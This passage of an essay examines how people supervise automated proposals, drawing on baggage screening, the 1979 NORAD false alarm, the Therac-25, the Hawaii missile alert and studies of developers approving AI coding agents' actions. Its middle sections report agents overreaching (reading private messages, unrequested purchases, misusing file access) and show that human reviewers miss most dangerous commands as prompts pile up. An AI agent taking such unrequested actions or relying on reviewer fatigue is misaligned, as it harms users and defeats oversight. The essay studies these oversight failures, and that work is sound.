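Planted images may also be too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for their sampling, they found that 34 percent either had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in a tray, 65 percent were unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags.

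A screener can catch a flawed test image by noticing the flaw, which doesn't help in finding a real bomb. The same could happen on a weapon console if, for example, planted tracks always started at full speed or lacked the small errors of real radar data. Operators would learn to spot the test, and their catch rate would be a poor measure of how well they catch real wrong targets.

### Does planting help people find real threats?

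Threat image projection is meant to measure screeners' performance and to improve it, but there is little evidence from airports that it improves performance. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and colleagues, which found that threat detection rose at airports using the system compared with those without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and real threats are too rare to provide a useful catch rate. The US also classifies its performance data.

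Laboratory experiments can answer part of the question, because the experimenter knows where all the targets are. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T among 12 letters in each of 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among these displays and circled each one after the student answered, the students found more of the ordinary targets.

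In the second experiment, students looked for two targets, a T and an O, that were equally rare in the ordinary displays. When all the planted targets were of one kind, detection of that kind improved most, and detection of the other kind did not improve. In the eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at letters that resembled the commonly planted target but did not examine more letters overall, which may explain this result.

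A final experiment with 81 students showed that planting cases can work even if people never learn which ones were planted. One target made up 80 percent of the planted cases, and the other made up 20 percent.

| | Catch rate without planting | Catch rate with planting |
|---|---|---|
| Target that made up 80% of planted cases | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Target that made up 20% of planted cases | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a significant change) |

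These averages include both students who received feedback after each planted case and students who did not. The benefit of planting did not differ significantly between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students who received it did better overall and because a missed planted target can't make targets seem more common unless the person who missed it finds out.

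The benefit may extend to targets of the same general kind. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. This suggests that planting simulated airliners on a weapon console might help operators notice other civilian aircraft, but do little to help them recognize a friendly missile battery that the software has labelled hostile.

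The amount of planting is another difficulty. In the final experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting a quarter of all displays raised the catch rate for the favoured target by only about 8 percentage points. Few commanders would accept a console on which a quarter of the proposals were fake.

It is also unclear whether planting test images improves sensitivity or just makes people more suspicious. Becker and colleagues think it improves sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise in their experiments. But false alarms were so rare (less than 2 percent) that the researchers could not calculate d′, the standard measure of sensitivity.

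Chen and Howe tested the idea with harder images. They asked whether one reader who also saw planted targets could outperform the Australian system for mammograms, in which two readers examine each image and a third settles disagreements. Real targets appeared in 4 percent of the images, and planting raised the overall prevalence to 44 percent. They told readers about the planting, to match what a clinic could ethically do.

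In the first experiment, which used letters, readers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. In the second, which used blurred discs that resembled tumours, readers found more targets and raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as under double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

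Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, and the comparison was with two readers per image, so the results do not show that planting test images is useless for a reader working alone. But they suggest that on difficult images, planting mainly shifts the response criterion, which is how readily readers report a target.

### Short bursts of practice

A less intrusive option is to give people a short practice session with frequent targets and feedback after each answer, then return them to ordinary work. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only this one helped people find rare targets.

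As Chen and Howe describe the experiment, people first trained on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, 2 percent of which contained a target. At intervals, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 practice images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on them. People missed no more targets in the ordinary images than in the practice ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

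Two later studies with professionals were more encouraging. Bursts both improved sensitivity and shifted the criterion among airport security officers and laboratory staff who examined samples for cervical cancer. Chen and Howe suggest that the benefit depends on the images, because a burst can restore sensitivity only where rarity has reduced it.

The main weakness is that the effect wears off within a few dozen images. A burst of practice at the start of a shift would do little for an operator who has to judge a wrong target six hours later. The 2007 experiment used 400 practice images for 1,000 ordinary ones, which is too many for a busy crew but perhaps not for one that handles a few engagements a week. Crews can also practice on a separate simulator, which keeps false targets off the live display.

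### When the rare item is the target to refuse

At an airport, the rare item is a weapon, and missing it lets the weapon through. At a weapon console where nearly all proposals are correct, the rare item is a target that the operator should refuse, and missing it means firing at an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The low-prevalence effect would make operators demand more evidence before refusing, so rare wrong targets would get through more often. (Later experiments on shooting decisions test a similar case, in which friends are rare.)

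The same operator may also have to watch a radar display for attackers. Most aircraft on the display are harmless, so the low-prevalence effect would lead the operator to overlook a real attack. In the consent prompts, however, almost every object is hostile, because the software has already picked out the threats. An operator who does both jobs could therefore take too long to suspect an aircraft on the display or to question whether one in a prompt is hostile.

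The consequences of errors change as well. If operators applied the looser criterion from the table of bag searches to 1,000 proposed engagements, 10 of them wrong, they would prevent about two wrongful shots but refuse to fire on about 56 more real threats. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the crew could reconsider a refusal in time and on what the threats were heading towards.

Screening research applies best to consoles where the operator has to find the evidence, for instance by comparing a track with flight plans and transponder signals. The operator might never open the window that shows an airliner's transponder code, much as a student in the eye-tracking experiment might never look at the target. If the prompt already displays the code next to the word "hostile", the operator has little left to search for, and the more relevant finding is that people can look at a rare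 item without recognising it.

### When exercise data reached live displays

In a military system, people may act on planted test data before anyone reveals that it is false, a risk that airports hardly face. The clearest example is an accident in which nobody meant to test the operators.

On 9 November 1979, displays at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software using a simulated third world war, which was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command posts.

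Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. Within about a minute, people at several command posts noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held an emergency conference and concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. NORAD reached its final assessment after eight minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

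The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that by then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's aircraft for commanding a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident in the press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

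The National Security Archive says early press reports distorted the event by blaming someone for loading the wrong tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

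A second false warning, in June 1980, came from routine messages that NORAD sent to check its communication lines. Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD later gave the test messages their own format.

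That remedy conflicts with the purpose of a planted case, which has to look real to the person it tests. A designer would have to hide the label from the operator while making sure that the weapon and every other command post could read it. Independent sensors could also give the test away. In 1979, NORAD's staff used them to recognize the false attack, because the simulated missiles appeared only on NORAD's processed display. Operators could likewise learn to spot a planted aircraft that appeared on one screen but not on the radar. If the designer fed the false aircraft into every sensor display, the crew would lose the cross-check that NORAD's staff used.

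Brown took the incident as evidence that human judgment could override a computer's mistake. People did overrule the computer, but that is weak evidence that they would have recognised a real attack. NORAD held 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, and none concerned a real attack, so someone who dismissed every warning would have been right each time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have coped with a real attack that began amid erroneous data. Regularly planting test threats would make that harder, because a crew used to them might lose time wondering whether a real threat was another test.

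## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks. It edits files, runs commands and installs other programs on the developer's machine, and it often stops to ask for permission before a step that could do damage. This request resembles consent to fire more closely than any other civilian prompt that researchers have studied, because the software proposes an action and a person clicks to start it.

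*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask people to approve individual actions. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

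These prompts usually show the command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, or being open to such misuse. Problems with human review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt told the user too little. One such prompt asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but the script contained harmful code. People rarely file a report when a prompt works, so these counts don't show how often prompts prevent harm.

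### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, much as baggage screening systems insert test images. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed.

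Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time. Their odds of refusing were about a quarter as high. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, the odds of rejecting a dangerous app halved with every 26 or so unchanging warnings, so they also fell to about a quarter over 50 warnings. The similar pace may be a coincidence, since the phone users saw their warnings over weeks.

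But repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had refused at the early rate of 17 percent throughout, about 179 would have refused the command and 874 would still have approved it. Some may have formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work with such tools. Others may have read the command without recognising the danger, or not read it because the earlier prompts had been harmless.

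The decline could have another explanation. Anthropic does not report randomly assigning testers to get the dangerous command early or late. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Each tester also received only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people instead of tracking each person's attention over time.

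The company also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 percent of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, much lower than the 1.4 of the radiologists who read planted mammograms during normal work. This estimate is rough because the 3 percent comes from different people.

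The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so it was reasonable for them to save the effort of reading. Developers protecting their own projects may do better, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation.

Some indirect evidence comes from real work. Of the Claude Code sessions with manual approval that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical.

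Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published these results while making an automatic check the default for many customers, and reported that this check blocked 89 percent of the commands shown to the testers. The announcement doesn't list those commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, a choice of commands that favoured the product seems unlikely to explain, on its own, why the testers caught only 13.6 percent. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the study did not test whether they are any better at catching danger there.

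### Approving plans and approving single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans.

The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, since most of the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. It also covers only the people and commands still subject to prompts. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands of this type. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. The users most inclined to approve everything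 therefore contribute fewer prompts to the figure.

The 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans either, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that people mostly look for this kind of mismatch. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54 percent said it had chosen a poor approach, and 51 percent said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent mentioned risky or destructive commands. Developers can compare the goal and approach in a plan with what they wanted, which is harder to do with a single command because it is often just a technical step.

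So people do refuse proposals from software when they have their own view to compare them with. A commander could likewise object to a plan that covers the wrong area or the wrong kinds of target. But a sound plan to engage hostile aircraft in one sector can still lead to a shot at an airliner that the software has misidentified, and nobody could see that error in the plan.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They point out that finished code stays on the screen, where a reviewer can return to it, while a developer facing a permission prompt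 has to predict, in the middle of other work, what an action will do. A person asked to consent to fire has to make the same sort of prediction.

The survey included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible, so the survey doesn't show that the safety-critical group missed more dangers. But it is evidence against assuming that people who handle dangerous systems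 will read their prompts more carefully.

### Reviewing code that agents have written

Yu and colleagues followed 400 reviewers who were checking finished code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, an agent can propose a change. A person then approves it, requests changes or only comments. The researchers took 11,429 reviews from a seven-month period in 2025, put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

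| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change.

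The agents' code may simply have improved, since their makers updated all of them that year. Yu and colleagues offer several findings against this reading, none of them decisive:

- The reviewers' leniency was specific to agents. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. But better agents would produce the same contrast.
- People who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of the four by similar amounts, about 9 or 10 percentage points. That could be a change in the reviewers, or it could be three products improving at once.
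- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. However, both increase together for every reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the data can hardly separate them.

The 22 percent fall in comments between the first and last tenth is also inconclusive, because reviewers who find fewer problems will both approve more and write less. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue.

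The data include no planted faults, so the study cannot measure the share of faults that reviewers caught. It shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more faults. They were not approving everything, since even in the last tenth more than half of the reviews ended without an approval.

### Eighteen decisions in a simulated day

People did far better at refusing in an experiment from August 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through one simulated day of errands and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass.

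The 113 participants included in the analysis worked under one of three arrangements. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group began by writing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

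| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the assistant asked | Overreach that went ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Person's own rules decide when to ask | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The rules were supposed to settle decisions in advance, but people chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, and then mostly said yes when asked. In a questionnaire before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. When the assistant later asked the group that wrote rules about actions they had answered "never" to, they approved 24 out of 56. This group felt no less in control than the others.

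Yan cannot say why this group approved more. Only people who had not chosen "never" received prompts, which leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. The last column of the table includes those decisions, and the gap is still about 20 points. Some of the rule-writers joined in a later round of recruitment without random assignment, but leaving them out gave a similar result.

Participants who decided on every action refused about 60 percent of the actions that overreached, while the coding testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The two studies differed in many ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single difference.

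| | Coding testers | People who decided on all 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a session | Sometimes more than 50 | 18 |
| Prompts that called for refusal | 1 | 7 |
| What the prompt showed | A computer command | A sentence in everyday language |
| The person's main task | Writing software | Supervising the assistant |
| Refused | 13.6% | About 60% |

The number of prompts can't be the main reason, because the testers refused only about 17 percent even early in a session. The lack of real consequences can't be the main reason either, because nobody in the simulated day had real money or messages at risk.

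The prevalence of overreach probably matters more. Overreach made up 39 percent of the 18 actions, but less than 2 percent of the prompts for a tester who had already seen 50 harmless ones. The low-prevalence effect would lead the testers to miss more of it. But a higher share of overreach didn't always lead to more refusals. When the model decided when to ask, 7 of the 10 prompts were overreach, and people still approved 46 percent of the overreach.

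The remaining differences all favoured the people in the simulated day. They needed no expertise to understand a request such as "Read your private messages". They had been told to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant, so answering the prompts was their task rather than an interruption. The questionnaire had also just asked them about several of the same kinds of action, which must have made them more wary. My best guess is that these three differences together explain more of the gap than fatigue does, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

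The studies also measure error differently. 88 percent of people allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight. This was counted as overreach, though many people would welcome it. Without that item, the approval rate for overreach falls from 40 to 32 percent, so the real gap between the studies is probably wider than the one in the table.

Like the coding testers, a weapon operator has to interpret technical information and rarely sees a proposal that should be refused. But the operator's main job is supervision, which makes the role closer to that of the people in the simulated day.

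### When prompts become familiar

Practitioners describe both fatigue and selective attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use coding agents and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, did not plan to read anything.

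In the survey, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. But 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, and 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these descriptions were accurate and typical, we would expect far more than 13.6 percent of testers to stop a clearly dangerous command. The survey respondents and the testers were different people, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust operators' own accounts of how closely they check.

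Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. The same caution applies to approvals logged by a weapon system.

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simulated reviewer who catches everything at first and then tires. After *n* prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

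r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of prompts that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points with each further prompt and levels off at 20 percent after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 possible agent actions, 83 of which needed human approval or an outright block. Software gave each action a risk score and sent the actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. Raising the threshold let more of the dangerous actions through without review, while lowering it tired the reviewer sooner.

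| Prompts before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was worse than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. Asking about everything could be better if the reviewer tired more slowly or the software ranked the risks badly.

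The coding testers' results fit the model's assumption that reviewers catch less as prompts accumulate. If the early and late rates do reflect fatigue, a dangerous command's chance of being caught falls from 17 percent to 5 percent when routine prompts push it from the start of a session to beyond the fiftieth prompt. The model's assumption that reviewers start out perfect looks much too optimistic. Cutting the number of prompts can at best keep people as attentive as they are when fresh, and the fresh testers still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

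## Two confirmations that failed: the Therac-25 and the Hawaii missile alert

Anthropic's testers could have stopped the dangerous command by reading it, because it was on the screen. In two well-documented failures, involving a radiotherapy machine in the 1980s and a false missile alert in 2018, the confirmation showed nothing that would have revealed the error.

### A machine that kept stopping

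The Therac-25 treated cancer near the surface of the body with an electron beam and deeper cancer with X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

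The operator ran the machine from a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. If the computer detected a serious fault, it suspended the treatment, and the operator had to reset the whole machine. If it classed the fault as minor, it only paused the treatment, and the operator could press P, for "proceed", to resume it with the same settings. The machine allowed this five times before it forced a reset. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

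Pauses were common. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, cites a therapist whose clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had been taught in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

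If each of the eleven machines paused ten times per working day, they would have paused about 44,000 times over the 19 months of the accidents. Only a handful of those pauses followed an overdose, so an operator who assumed every pause was harmless would almost always have been right.

### What the operator saw in Texas

In March 1986 an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, which most treatments required, when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned the beam on.

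The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested, which suggested an underdose. She immediately pressed P, as she normally did after a pause, and got the same message and low reading.

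The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. She couldn't see or hear him because the video and audio links to the room weren't working. He died of complications from the overdose five months later.

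Three weeks after that first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning. She rushed into the room. The sound gave her information that the error code did not, although the earlier accident had also given her reason to be wary. This patient died within three weeks, apparently from a single exposure, so declining to press P could not have saved him.

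### The fault behind the pause

The hospital's physicist worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Once the software registered a complete prescription, it chose the beam settings and began to adjust the magnets, which took about 8 seconds. If the operator typed a correction after that point, the software could miss it, even though another part of the program moved the machine's turntable to suit the corrected treatment. The beam could then be set for one treatment and the turntable for another, and the software apparently never checked whether they matched.

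The dose display was probably wrong because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The physicist's own first measurement was far too low for the same reason. The software did not warn operators when the detectors were overwhelmed.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault but injured nobody, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. When students at the University of Chicago practised on a Therac-20, their unusual ways of editing blew fuses, sometimes three times a week. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner point out that AECL never justified this number. The 1987 recall added hardware safeguards.

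### What habituation explains about the Therac-25

Habituation, or a learned habit of pressing P, could explain why the operator in Tyler continued at once instead of calling the physicist, but not the first overdose, which happened before the machine paused.

An attentive operator might well have pressed P too. In the July 1985 accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the display read "no dose" after each attempt. The operator pressed P four times, which Leveson and Turner describe as standard procedure, before the machine forced a reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Someone who read "no dose" carefully and believed it would have concluded that the patient still needed the treatment. The evidence suggests that these mistakes came from a false reading, and it doesn't show that more attention to the screen would have prevented them.

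Repetition did contribute in a different way, because long practice had made the operator in Tyler quick at editing, and only quick editing set off the fault. In the original design, operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the terminal, where the computer compared the two. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the values with the return key. Retyping might have slowed the Tyler operator enough to avoid the fault.

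Leveson and Turner say that shortcuts like this one made the machine easier to use but less safe. They still call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. The Therac-20's record supports them, since its hardware protected patients from the same fault no matter what operators did.

The Therac-25's P key resumed a treatment that had already done harm, whereas a consent-to-fire prompt appears before the weapon fires. A closer military parallel would be a request to fire a second missile because the console reports that the first one missed. If that report is false, even an operator who reads it carefully may approve.

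### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In Hawaii, the confirmation came before the harm. The state's emergency management agency had been practising for a North Korean missile attack, often without telling staff in advance. On 13 January the midnight shift supervisor decided to run such a drill at the morning shift change, to train the incoming staff under difficult conditions. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and was not in place to oversee it.

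Wiley (2018) gave this account and the times below in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, written for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The midnight supervisor phones three officers, posing as the US military's Pacific Command, and plays a recording |
| 8:07 | One officer sends a live missile alert to the whole state |
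| 8:08 | The alert sounds on that officer's own phone |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, which does not recall the alert or tell anyone that it was false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, televisions and radios |

The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Exercise material looked like evidence of an attack, as it had at NORAD in 1979.

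To send the alert, the officer chose a template from a menu that listed test and live alerts together. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes". The prompt had the same wording for a test and did not show the message again, so anyone who had picked the wrong template could not have discovered the mistake from it.

Drills also taught officers that answering "yes" was harmless. According to the drill steps listed in the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), staff pretended to sound the sirens but actually operated the alert software. The agency had completed 26 such drills without sending anything to the public. It ran six of them on one day, eight days before the false alert, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert*.

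That doesn't make habituation a good explanation for this officer's click. He told reporters that he had taken part in about five of the drills, and the agency had replaced its alert software only in mid-December. That is little repetition compared with the dozens of warnings students saw in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. He may have seen the same question in other tests, but nobody has reported how often.

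### Mistake or slip?

On the day of the alert, the governor described a slip, saying that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say*, 2018). The employee later said he had believed the attack was real, which would make the alert a mistake rather than a slip.

The officer who sent the Hawaii alert did not speak to the FCC's investigators, who had only a written statement passed on by his agency. It said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". Wiley told the FCC in January that its staff could not fully judge whether this was true, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered a phrase from the recording. In Civil Beat's *Hawaii Man Says He's Devastated About Sending Missile Alert* (2018), the officer said that he had been off sick, which the FCC had misread as a refusal to talk, and that he wrote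 the statement three days after the alert. By then he could have learned the wording from colleagues, so his accurate memory only modestly supports his account.

The officer's record supports it more strongly. Oliveira found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) identifies the drills as a fire test and a tsunami test. The officer said he didn't recall confusing them with real events.

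But every colleague in the room heard the word "exercise". The officer said he missed the start of the call because the phone was not yet on speaker, but the recording ended by repeating "exercise" three times. He also had a reason to prefer his account, since responding to an apparent attack as trained sounds better than choosing the wrong menu option.

The official reports differ in how firmly they settle the question. The Los Angeles Times (2018) wrote that both the state and federal inquiries had ruled out an accidental click. Oliveira's report presents the officer's claim alongside his colleagues' accounts without deciding whether he was telling the truth. The FCC's final report in April stated that he "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). But McGinnis (2018), previewing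 the findings for the Senate a few days earlier in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, still cited the written statement as the evidence for his belief. A mistake is the more likely explanation, but the final report's firmer wording doesn't seem to reflect new evidence.

### Which safeguards would have worked

The value of each safeguard depends on which explanation is right.

| Safeguard | If he believed the attack was real | If he meant to send a test |
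|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names the live alert | He confirms it, because that is what he wants to send | He may notice the error, if he reads the prompt |
| A separate system for live alerts | He logs in to the live system | He would have to enter the wrong system first, which is unlikely |
| A second officer's approval | A colleague who knows it is a drill can stop him | A colleague can stop him by checking the template |

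Oliveira recommended making users confirm that they want to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". An officer who was "100 percent sure" that a missile was coming would have confirmed it. Separate drill and live systems would not have stopped him either if he could choose between them, as Wiley says operators in the industry commonly can. They would prevent this kind of mistake only if someone else, such as a supervisor who knew about the drill, controlled access to the live system. The same applies to a weapon console with a training mode.

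McGinnis testified that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since nobody else believed the attack was real. That is plausible, but it depends on the second officer having better information than the first. If the whole room had misheard the recording, two approvals would have been no safer than one. The officer who sent the alert said that his colleagues "went about their tasks like it was real", and one of them, in a hurry, might have approved the alert without looking at the template.

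The agency did adopt a two-person rule. Hara's *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (2018), a wider state review, found that not every shift had required two people to send a missile alert and that the software could not enforce this. A second sign-in takes some time, and according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), there would be 12 to 15 minutes left to warn the public of a real missile. That is probably enough for another officer to check a message, but an air-defence crew may have much less time.

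The agency also began telling supervisors about drills in advance. It asked its software vendor to separate tests from live alerts more clearly, but that request was still pending when the FCC published its final report, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The FCC recommended separate systems, a prompt with specific wording, and drill messages that never contain "this is not a drill".

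Another remedy was a template for correcting a false alert. The correction had taken 38 minutes largely because the agency had never planned for one. Staff had to work out which type of message to send, and they wrongly believed that they had to consult the federal emergency agency, FEMA, first. A weapon crew could likewise prepare a command to abort a missile in flight, if the missile accepts one, but could not reverse the strike after the missile hit.

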